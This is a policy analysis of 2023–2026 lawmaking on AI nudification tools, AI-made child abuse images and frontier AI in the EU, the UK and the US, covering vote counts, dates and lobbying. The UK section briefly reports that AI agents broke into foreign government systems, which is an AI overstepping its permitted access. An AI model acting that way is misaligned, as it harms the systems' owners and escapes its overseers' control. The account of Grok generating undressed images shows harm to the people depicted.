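Estimates of the number of non-consensual deepfakes vary widely. Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, estimated that there were at least 6,700 on 5 and 6 January. Koever (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, writes of millions within a few days. The figures probably cover different periods or count different things.

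A Commission spokesperson called the images "clearly illegal". An existing directive already required member states to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm, but it applies to the person who shares an image, after the image exists. Koever explains that a ban in the AI Act would shift the focus to the companies that offer the tools. Specialists had also long wanted a rule based on whether the person shown had consented.

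As in Kingdon's account, a shocking case arose when specialists already had a proposal and a suitable bill happened to be open. The open bill mattered because only the Commission can formally propose most EU laws, but Parliament and the Council can amend its proposals. The same images also prompted new measures in Britain.

### Eight months from mandate to ban

By March 2026 both Parliament and the Council wanted the delay and the ban. The Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March, and Parliament's full chamber followed on 26 March. They disagreed on when the ban should start. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP in the liberal Renew group and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, thought it could apply as early as July. The Council wanted a date around February 2027, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*.

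Negotiators took three rounds to agree. The late April round collapsed over industrial AI, particularly how far the Act should apply to products that safety laws already cover, such as machines and medical devices. Greens/EFA's *Deal to ban AI nudifier tools by the end of 2026* (2026) blamed the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, for trying to exempt German industry. Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement* also describes industrial AI as a big part of the negotiations.

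Negotiators reached a provisional deal early on 7 May. It moved machinery from the Act's direct high-risk rules to the separate machinery safety law, into which the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements. The deal did not exempt medical devices or toys in this way. The ban would start on 2 December 2026, between the two institutions' preferred dates, and now explicitly named child sexual abuse material.

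| Vote in Parliament, 2026 | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead committees, 18 March | 101 | 9 | 8 |
| Full chamber, 26 March | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| Lead committees on the deal, 2 June | 93 | 4 | 15 |
| Full chamber on the deal, 16 June | 423 | 57 | 174 |

The Council gave its final approval on 29 June. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), the law was signed on 8 July and published on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old high-risk deadline, which had put pressure on everyone to finish.

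### What the ban covers

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* adds two entries to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers AI systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for lawful work such as police investigations and safety testing.

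The ban works differently for the company that supplies a tool and for whoever uses it:

- **Tools made for the purpose:** nobody may put a system on the EU market if its intended purpose is to make this material.
- **General tools without safeguards:** nobody may put a system on the market if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.
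- **Use:** a "deployer", the Act's word for an organisation or professional using AI, may not use any system in order to make this material.

The rule on general tools is aimed at cases like Grok, a chatbot with many uses that users found would also generate undressed images of people. Safeguards could include removing abuse images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. Developers may still build models capable of producing such images, as long as the product they release reliably prevents it.

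The ban deliberately leaves out cartoonish images, partial nudity that shows no intimate parts, and edits that expose no more than the original image. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photo would fall under criminal law instead. Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance told Koever that limiting the ban to "identifiable" people could create loopholes in enforcement.

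Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever limit applies.

### What moved and what stayed

| Rule | Earlier date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
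| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on nudification tools and AI-made child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The people who wait longest for protection are those rights groups had wanted the Act to protect from the start, such as job applicants and migrants whom a system might wrongly reject. Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the high-risk rules excessive, was also dissatisfied. She called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because companies will face much the same obligations once the extra time runs out.

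The amendment barely changes the duties on general-purpose models, including the extra ones for models with systemic risk. It drops the Commission's power to give a code of practice formal legal force across the EU. Instead, the Commission must publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate, and developers can rely on a code it finds adequate. The reasons for delaying the high-risk rules did not really apply to these duties, because developers already had their Code of Practice and the Commission enforces the duties itself, so there was no need to wait for national authorities.

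Enforcement began on schedule on 2 August 2026, the European Commission announced the next day in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The amendment also strengthened the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. The Office alone now supervises most AI products built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The Commission gains similar authority over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines.

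Grok falls into both groups, because xAI makes the model and the chatbot and X is a very large platform. The Commission had proposed centralising this supervision in November 2025, before anyone had used Grok's new feature, so the new powers did not originate with the scandal. Parliament and the Council mainly added exceptions that keep national authorities in charge of areas such as policing, border control and finance.

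### The ban's first days

On 2 December 2026 the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their app stores, search engine and social networks. It made the request under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the biggest nudification sites remained accessible in at least two EU countries. Only one, which operated under Estonian law, seemed to have gone offline. The ten most popular sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over 6 million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). Green MEPs, who commissioned the research, said that none of the sites had effective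 safeguards. Mantzarlis wrote only that outsiders could not verify the safeguards.

National authorities are responsible for much of the enforcement against small sites, and some of those authorities did not exist. A week earlier, Austria's Green party, Grüne (2026), had reported that three member states still lacked the basis for enforcing the ban. Austria, one of the three, had missed its August 2025 deadline for naming an authority. The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

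Legislators officially postponed the high-risk rules, in most cases by sixteen months, because guidance and authorities were not yet in place. They let the ban start without waiting for either. A fair technical defence is that a ban on selling a product is easier to follow than a long list of requirements on data, documentation and testing. Still, the difference suggests that practical obstacles were not the only reason for the delay, and that legislators were more willing to accept a rough start when the victims were easy to picture.

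### Who wanted which part

The Greens campaigned hardest for the ban. Their negotiator was the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak, and the Austrian MEP Lena Schilling, herself a target of deepfakes, became one of the ban's most visible advocates. McNamara also pushed for it. After the June vote he said that the tools harm real people, "overwhelmingly women".

Many of his colleagues were among those people. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites that host or promote sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 MEPs. It linked 50 MEPs to such material, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in Parliament. The link was often indirect. For 22 MEPs it was a page that placed a nudification app next to their biography or portrait, and only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. The study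 came out in October, too late to affect the votes, but some MEPs would have known about their own cases. Victims of abuse rarely have this much direct power over the law, which may help explain why the ban had support in every institution.

The Commission wanted the delay, and so did much of industry. IAPP's *MEPs reach preliminary political agreement on AI omnibus* reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body, welcomed the new dates for high-risk AI but complained that MEPs had shortened the grace period for marking AI content. Forty-eight trade associations wrote to both institutions to ask for further cuts. In Parliament, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party and the other lead negotiator, strongly supported the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the June vote, she told entrepreneurs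 that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

Kokalari and McNamara both backed the nudification ban and the later deadlines. Kokalari spent most of her speech on red tape and ended with a sentence about the ban on AI-made child abuse material. McNamara defended the later deadlines as providing legal certainty and was proudest of the nudification ban. The Council and, by May, the Commission also supported both measures.

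Outside the EU institutions, no company or campaign group appears to have lobbied for the ban and the later deadlines together. If there was a bargain, politicians made it among themselves. The trade bodies' public statements dealt with deadlines and paperwork, while rights and consumer groups mostly attacked the deregulation. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) argued that the bill should never have existed in this form and that the result would embolden industry lobbying. The consumer association BEUC objected to the machinery exemption. In California, by contrast, companies and children's groups campaigned jointly.

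### Did the ban help the delay through?

Tech Policy Press' *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* provides the best evidence for a trade. It says that the left of Parliament, a minority since the 2024 election, chose to use its political capital on the ban and made concessions on other issues. The ban also made the package easier to defend in public. The Commission's headline for the May deal mentioned both simpler rules to boost innovation and a ban to "protect citizens". An MEP who disliked the delay could not vote against the final text without also voting against protection for abused women and children.

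The timing counts against a strong version of this claim. The Commission proposed the delay before the scandal, with the same outer dates that became law. The Council and Parliament had both accepted the delay by March, before they began negotiating with each other. The April talks broke down over industrial AI, not the ban.

The margins also suggest that the delay did not need much help from the ban to pass. For the June text to fail, 183 of its 423 supporters would have had to vote against it. Even if all 174 abstainers had also opposed it, 96 supporters would have had to switch. But every recorded vote was on a text that contained both the ban and the delay, so nobody knows how many MEPs on the left or in the centre would have opposed a delay on its own.

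The drop in support between March and June is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Some abstainers may have disliked the delay or the machinery exemption but not wanted to vote against the ban. Others may have wanted more deregulation than the deal offered. The ban was in both versions, so it cannot by itself explain the change.

There is stronger evidence that the delay helped the ban than the reverse. Without an open bill, supporters of a ban would have had to persuade the Commission to propose one and then start the procedure from the beginning. The institutions also had to finish the omnibus quickly, because the old high-risk rules would have taken effect on 2 August. The ban applied less than a year after the Grok images appeared. EDRi's objection to reopening the Act was reasonable, but reopening it also allowed the ban to be added so quickly.

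If the left did give something up for the ban, it was in the high-risk rules, which protect other recognisable groups such as job applicants and people dealing with the police. Even there, the left kept some protections. Companies that judge their own systems not to be high-risk still have to register them, a requirement the Commission had wanted to drop. None of the accounts of the negotiations describes a concession on the most capable models.

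Crowding out could still happen during enforcement. The AI Office, which checks how developers handle biological weapons risks and loss of control, now also has to police nudification by general chatbots. The amendment's preamble calls for the Commission to give the Office enough permanent expert staff but does not set a number.

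## The United Kingdom, 2023–2026: child protection laws and the promised frontier AI bill

The Labour Party promised, in a single sentence of its manifesto for the July 2024 UK election, "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour won a majority of more than 150 seats. The deepfake offence took effect on 6 February 2026, and Parliament has since passed more laws on AI-made abuse images. By early December 2026 ministers had not introduced a bill on the most powerful models.

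The government's majority in the House of Commons was large enough to pass either law, so votes there cannot explain the difference. Child protection may have taken time or attention that the frontier bill needed, but ministers and their critics have mostly pointed to other causes, especially copyright, economic growth and relations with the United States.

### Bletchley and its critics

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister before the election, made the risks of frontier models a focus of British policy. On 1 and 2 November 2023 he hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced models. He also set up the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests such models. He saw no need to rush into legislation, and companies agreed voluntarily to let governments test their models.

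Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, organised it with two campaign groups, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that was preoccupied with remote existential risks and left out the communities and workers most affected by AI. Their examples included people fired or unfairly profiled for a loan by an algorithm. They also objected that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules.

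The letter is good evidence that rights groups had little say over the agenda at Bletchley, but weaker evidence that the summit kept them from getting a law, since Sunak was not offering one on either subject. Researchers have since used surveys and experiments to study the separate question of whether talk of extreme risks distracts people from present harms.

Child-protection groups tried to get their concerns onto the summit's agenda instead of attacking it. In July 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed, urged Sunak to make AI-generated abuse images a priority at the summit. In the week of the summit, the Home Office and the IWF held a separate event at which TikTok, Snapchat, Stability AI and others signed a statement on these images. The IWF therefore had a working relationship with both ministers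 and AI companies before Labour came to power.

### A bill postponed, 2024–2025

The new Labour government cautiously repeated the party's promise in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out its programme. Ministers would seek to establish suitable legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but their list of planned bills did not include it. That autumn Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that a bill would follow in 2025 and would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties.

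The government's priorities shifted early in 2025. In January it adopted an AI Opportunities Action Plan, which was mainly about growth, data centres and the use of AI in public services. In February Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Days later, on 14 February, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). He said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to work on criminal misuse of AI, including child abuse images.

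The new remit made one agency responsible for both frontier risks and child abuse but excluded discrimination, a subject of the Bletchley letter. Drafts of the EU's Code of Practice reflected a similar choice at about the same time.

Later that month the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the frontier bill to align with the Trump administration. A dispute over copyright then delayed it further. The government had suggested letting developers train AI on published works unless the owners opted out, which angered musicians, writers and newspapers. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords without a party, led a campaign by peers to make developers disclose which works they had used. On 12 May 2025 the Lords voted by 272 to 125 to add her proposal to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The Commons removed it, and the Lords sent back new versions before giving way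 in June.

That month newspapers reported that Kyle was planning one comprehensive bill on safety and copyright, which would have to wait for the next parliamentary session. He had originally described a short bill covering a handful of companies. The safety rules now depended on settling copyright, the most bitterly contested question in British AI policy.

Members of both Houses tried to revive the subject. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had already steered a bill for a new AI regulator through the Lords, but it fell when Sunak called the election. He reintroduced it in March 2025. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, had signed up more than 100 parliamentarians by December 2025 in support of binding rules on the most powerful systems. By September 2026 peers were asking for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to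 *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026). The issue had supporters across the parties, but backbench bills rarely become law unless the government gives them parliamentary time.

### An offence for tools that make abuse images

British law already banned creating, possessing or sharing AI-made child abuse images, but not owning software designed to make them. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes how offenders take an ordinary image model, train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the result.

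The Home Office announced a new offence in early February 2025 and included it in the Crime and Policing Bill, which it introduced on 25 February. Kidron had already proposed something similar for the data bill. The Commons passed the crime bill on 18 June by 312 votes to 95. The vote is weak evidence of MPs' views on AI, because the bill also covered shoplifting, protests, knives and much else. The bill became law on 29 April 2026.

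Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a "CSA image-generator" (CSA stands for child sexual abuse). The term covers any program, data file, online service or other "thing" made or adapted to create such images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. People have a defence if they received the tool unasked and did not keep it for long, or if they had no reason to suspect what it was. Police investigators, the intelligence services and Ofcom, which regulates online safety, also have defences. If a company commits the offence, a director who agreed to it is also guilty. Equivalent sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland.

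The factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" when other people misuse their models. The offence targets people who adapt a model for abuse. A company whose general image model readily produces abuse images because it has poor safeguards would therefore probably not commit this offence, although the EU's ban does cover general systems without reasonable safeguards.

It is unclear when the offence will start to apply. Ministers choose when most of the Act takes effect. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF, says only some provisions came into force on 29 June 2026. A second DWF guide lists image generators among the measures already in force, but in late August the official online text of the Act still marked section 72 as not in force. The firm may have meant the Act's separate offence on generators of intimate images.

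### Letting approved testers in

The criminal law also prevented companies from testing whether their own models could make child abuse images, because a successful test would itself create an illegal image. On 12 November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to the crime bill that would allow approved organisations to run these tests. The technology department's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), named AI developers and the IWF as possible testers. The amendment would also let testers check for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent.

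Before anyone can be approved to test under the clause, a minister must write regulations that set out who may test and under what conditions. Both Houses of Parliament must approve those regulations, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. In the Lords debate of 27 November, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the case for the clause was that companies could find weaknesses in their models and "design out harmful outputs".

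The law gives companies a safe way to test but does not require them to do so. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to go further. The National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC), a leading British children's charity, argued that developers should have a legal duty to use the new provision.

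The clause imposed no new costs on developers and protected them from prosecution. It was therefore much easier for industry to accept than the frontier bill Kyle had described, which would have made testing compulsory.

### What the charities brought

The IWF supplied much of the evidence for these measures. In October 2023 it reported that its analysts had found more than 20,000 AI-made images on one dark web forum in a single month. They assessed some of these and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. The government's factsheet relies on later IWF findings, including a webpage with links to adapted AI models of 128 named victims of abuse. The IWF could tell ministers about particular children whose images offenders were already using, whereas campaigners for frontier regulation mostly have to argue about what may happen.

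According to the press release on the testing clause, reports of AI-made abuse material more than doubled, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same period of 2025. Each report in this count is a webpage, which may hold one image or hundreds. The number of individual images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, though these totals appear only in a note at the end of the release. The most severe category grew from 2,621 items to 3,086.

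The factsheet also gives a 26,385 per cent rise in AI-made abuse videos, to 3,443 in 2025, which works out at about 13 the year before. The increase is real and alarming, but the percentage is so large mostly because there were so few videos to begin with.

The IWF also stood to gain an official role from the testing clause. Kerry Smith, its chief executive, said the announcement "could be a vital step". Much of the charity's money comes from its member internet companies, so it had some reason to prefer laws they would accept. The government's documents don't show the IWF dropping a demand to please these companies, but a demand it chose not to make would be hard to detect there.

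Since 2021, the IWF and the NSPCC have also jointly run Report Remove, a service for people under 18 who fear that a sexual picture of them is circulating. The child submits the picture through the NSPCC's Childline service, and the IWF adds the picture's digital fingerprint to a list that companies use to block images. The service needs no new law, but fingerprints only catch pictures that somebody has already found, and an image model can produce a new one every few seconds. The charities therefore had good reason to turn their attention to the models.

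In April 2024, two American non-profits obtained "Safety by Design" commitments from ten companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The non-profits were Thorn, which builds tools for detecting child abuse material, and All Tech Is Human, a network of people who work on technology's effects on society. The companies promised to remove abuse images from training data, test their models for this kind of misuse before release, and keep working on the problem afterwards.

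British law made part of that promise hard to keep, because the most direct way to test a model was illegal. The testing clause offered a way around this. Thorn's influence on the clause was probably indirect, since neither the press release nor the factsheet mentions the commitments. The commitments were also voluntary and bound only the ten companies that made them, which did not include xAI, the developer of Grok.

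### Deepfakes, nudification tools and chatbots

The ban on sexually explicit deepfakes, the other half of Labour's manifesto sentence, became law in June 2025 through the same data bill that was the subject of the copyright fight. Section 138 made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence was still not in force seven months later, at the time of the scandal over Grok's sexual images in January 2026. On 15 January a justice minister signed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, which brought it into force three weeks later. Ministers alone controlled the starting date, so the scandal very probably brought it forward.

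The scandal had less influence on the ban on nudification tools, which the government had already announced in December 2025 as part of its strategy on violence against women and girls. That ban is now in the Crime and Policing Act. According to *Online Safety*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the offences on both kinds of image generator apply to companies as well as individuals. The Act also gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid report, and makes people who fail to comply personally criminally liable.

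The Online Safety Act 2023 puts duties on search engines and on services where users share content with one another, so a chatbot that only talks to one person at a time could fall outside it. In February 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to close this gap through the crime bill. The resulting Act requires chatbots such as Grok to protect users from illegal content, including sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). Like most of the Act, this duty depends on ministers setting a starting date. It covers only illegal content, so it does not directly address a companion chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to depend on it without breaking any law.

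### Frontier AI reaches a cyber bill

Frontier AI returned to the UK political agenda in the autumn of 2026, after companies' AI agents had broken into foreign government systems in a series of incidents and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about human extinction. Andy Burnham was now prime minister, and his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to a parliamentary committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

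Days later, at Labour's conference, he argued that a bill was unnecessary because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

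Breese quotes John Buyers of the law firm CMS, who said that Narayan was "overstating the position", because a developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a civil lawsuit, which is different from a ban. A bigger problem with Narayan's argument is that even a strict British copyright law does little about models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain. In its case against Stability AI, Getty Images dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain.

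Within two weeks Narayan's tone had changed. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He mentioned nudification tools, deepfake fraud and frontier agents in the opening passage of a statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), but the new action he announced was about cyber defence and runaway agents. He said ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the Lords, could deal with "loss of control" and near misses.

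On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to that bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and more detailed regulations to follow. Smith's UnHerd opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), read the clause much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause's effect will depend largely on the regulations. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and the bill was still before Parliament at the end of that month.

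Some MPs wanted much more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, concluded that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It identified ten gaps, including the lack of a legal power for AISI to obtain models, a duty to report incidents, and a power to stop a dangerous release. It also recommended criminal penalties for people who misuse models, so it treated frontier safety rules and penalties for misuse as parts of one system.

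Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a frontier AI law on 6 December. In a BBC interview described by Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, he argued that Britain might lose access to the newest models if it legislated alone. He also opposed compulsory independent testing before release. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away.

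| Measure | Where it is | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating or requesting intimate images of adults without consent | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| Tools for making AI child abuse images | Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Law since 29 April 2026; official text still marked it as not in force in late August |
| Approved testing of models for illegal images | Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Law, but ministers must make regulations before testing can begin |
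| Nudification tools, 48-hour removal and chatbot duties | Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Law; starting dates set by ministers |
| AI-related cyber incidents | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Amendment tabled on 19 October; bill still before Parliament in late November |
| Binding rules for the most powerful models | None | No bill introduced |

### What held the frontier bill back

Breese describes legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm, but there is little sign that this tension kept the frontier bill out of Parliament. Ministers put the child-protection measures into a data bill and a crime bill that they were taking through Parliament anyway, and added several of them as amendments. The cyber amendment shows that they could do the same for frontier AI when they wanted to.

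The dates also count against crowding out. Ministers had postponed the frontier bill by June 2025, five months before they proposed the testing clause and seven months before the Grok scandal. The offence on image-making tools was announced in the same month as the first reported delay, but none of the reasons ministers gave for the delay concerned children. Governments decide in private which bills get parliamentary time, so a trade could have happened without leaving a public record.

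Copyright is a better explanation for 2025. The Lords' votes are on record, and the plan to combine copyright with safety emerged while the two Houses were still arguing. Copyright explains less about 2026, when Narayan cited existing copyright law as a reason to do without a frontier bill. Growth policy probably made ministers more cautious throughout, but is hard to link to any one decision. The government could also have argued, as its critics on the committee did, that people will adopt AI faster if they trust it.

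Fear of losing American cooperation has the most direct support, since Reynolds named it himself. His admission is more believable than the usual official explanation because it is awkward for a minister to make. Constantin also cites a *Guardian* report that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. The fear had a basis, because the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States from the newest models earlier in 2026, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. AISI resumed its tests only after weeks of talks.

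American companies also have to obey the British rules on deepfakes and chatbots, so ministers were willing to pass some laws that might annoy Washington. They may have treated a frontier law differently because Britain stood to lose access to unreleased models. Ofcom can enforce rules on a chatbot already on sale without its maker's cooperation, whereas AISI needs companies to hand over models before release. Reynolds's broader claim that no single country could pass a frontier law is hard to accept when California already has one. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The American block on foreign testers came when Britain had no frontier law, so going without one had not protected AISI's access.

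## The TAKE IT DOWN Act: victims, platforms and Congress

The United States adopted a 48-hour removal rule for intimate images in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, about a year before Britain adopted one. President Donald Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. Large technology companies endorsed the bill, no senator objected, and only two House members voted against it. Its Senate sponsors, Texas Republican Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, both later worked on a bill about catastrophic risks from AI, a rare case of the same legislators taking up both kinds of risk.

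### A crime and a deadline

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images online without the consent of the person shown. The crime covers real images and "digital forgeries", meaning AI-made or altered images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also prove, among other things, that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. If the victim is under 18, they must prove that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse sexual desire. The maximum prison term is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. The Act also criminalizes threats to publish, but not making an image without sharing it.

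The removal rule applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what their users post, and to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. A victim sends a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Act's criminal provisions took effect at once, but Congress gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the rule, even against non-profit organisations, which it usually cannot regulate.

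It is unclear whether the removal rule covers deepfakes. The criminal sections treat "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, while the removal section mentions only intimate visual depictions. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a Congressional Research Service legal analysis for members of Congress, notes that a court could read this as leaving deepfakes out. The reading that includes them seems stronger, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction.

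### The teenagers and their senator

Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate used an AI app to put a nude body on a photo from her Instagram account. She testified that she woke on 2 October 2023 to messages from a friend who had seen the pictures circulating (Berry, 2024, *Testimony of Ms. Elliston Berry*). Later that month, Francesca Mani learned that classmates had made similar images of her and other girls at her school (Mani, 2024, *Testimony of Ms. Francesca Mani*). Both spoke on 26 June 2024 at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing titled "Take It Down: Ending Big Tech's Complicity In Revenge Porn".

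Berry's mother had already contacted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican. His office replied in April 2024 and later flew her to Washington to discuss a bill. Cruz told The Texas Tribune (2025) that Berry was "the impetus for this bill". He and Berry's mother said Snapchat left up the accounts that had targeted Berry until after the family brought the case to Cruz. Many states already banned so-called revenge pornography, but many of their laws did not cover AI-made images. A 2022 federal law only let victims sue the person who had shared a picture.

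Berry's case made the subject urgent, but a release from Sen. Amy Klobuchar's office traces the legislation to a bill she introduced in 2017 with Richard Burr, a Republican, and Kamala Harris. Supporters also presented the problem as a local one. A letter led by RAINN, the largest American organisation against sexual violence, mentioned the singer Taylor Swift and then "teenage girls at high schools in your community".

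### Two attempts to pass it

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously in the summer of 2024. By then more than 60 organisations supported it, including police unions, victims' groups, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, IBM and the US Chamber of Commerce, according to the committee's *Broad Coalition Urges Swift Passage of Sen. Cruz’s TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The full Senate passed the bill on 3 December, and congressional leaders attached it to a government funding bill. Elon Musk, whose platform X had lobbied for the Act, then campaigned against the funding bill, and Republicans cut the Act from it, The Independent reported.

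The sponsors reintroduced the bill in the new Congress, and the Senate passed it a second time on 13 February 2025. In March, First Lady Melania Trump joined Cruz at a public roundtable with Berry and other victims, where House leaders promised to move the bill forward. The president told Congress that he looked forward to signing it. By April the bill had more than 120 listed supporters, including Google, Snap, Amazon and X, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cruz and Klobuchar’s Bipartisan TAKE IT DOWN Act Clears House Committee*.

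The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Act by 49 votes to 1 on 8 April, after rejecting every amendment. Democrats had tried to attach the Kids Online Safety Act, a broader bill on how platforms treat children. The committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, replied that keeping the Senate's text would allow a quick vote, as Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Committee Passes Take It Down Act 49-1* (2025) reported. Any change would have sent the bill back to the Senate. The House passed it on 28 April by 409 votes to 2.

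The First Lady probably helped most at this last stage. The Senate had already passed the bill before she took it up, but the House had let it die in December. Few Republicans would have wanted to stall a bill that both Trumps publicly supported.

### Why companies could afford to support it

| Who | What the Act requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| People who publish the images or threaten to | Not to do so, on pain of prison | Federal prosecutors |
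| Platforms that host the images | Remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | FTC, with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation |
| Developers of image models and nudification tools | Nothing about how they build, test or release them | Nobody |

The new duty was close to what the largest platforms already did. When Meta endorsed the bill, it mentioned its support for two existing services that help people get intimate images removed. Smaller companies had more to fear from a 48-hour deadline, but Internet Works, a coalition representing some of them, said that committee changes to the bill had made compliance easier for small and medium-sized firms.

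The Act also limits platforms' legal liability. It gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores their requests, so only the FTC can act on a missed deadline. It also protects platforms from liability for removing lawful pictures in good faith. Congress did not change Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from many claims over what their users post, and the Congressional Research Service expects that some platforms might invoke it even against the FTC.

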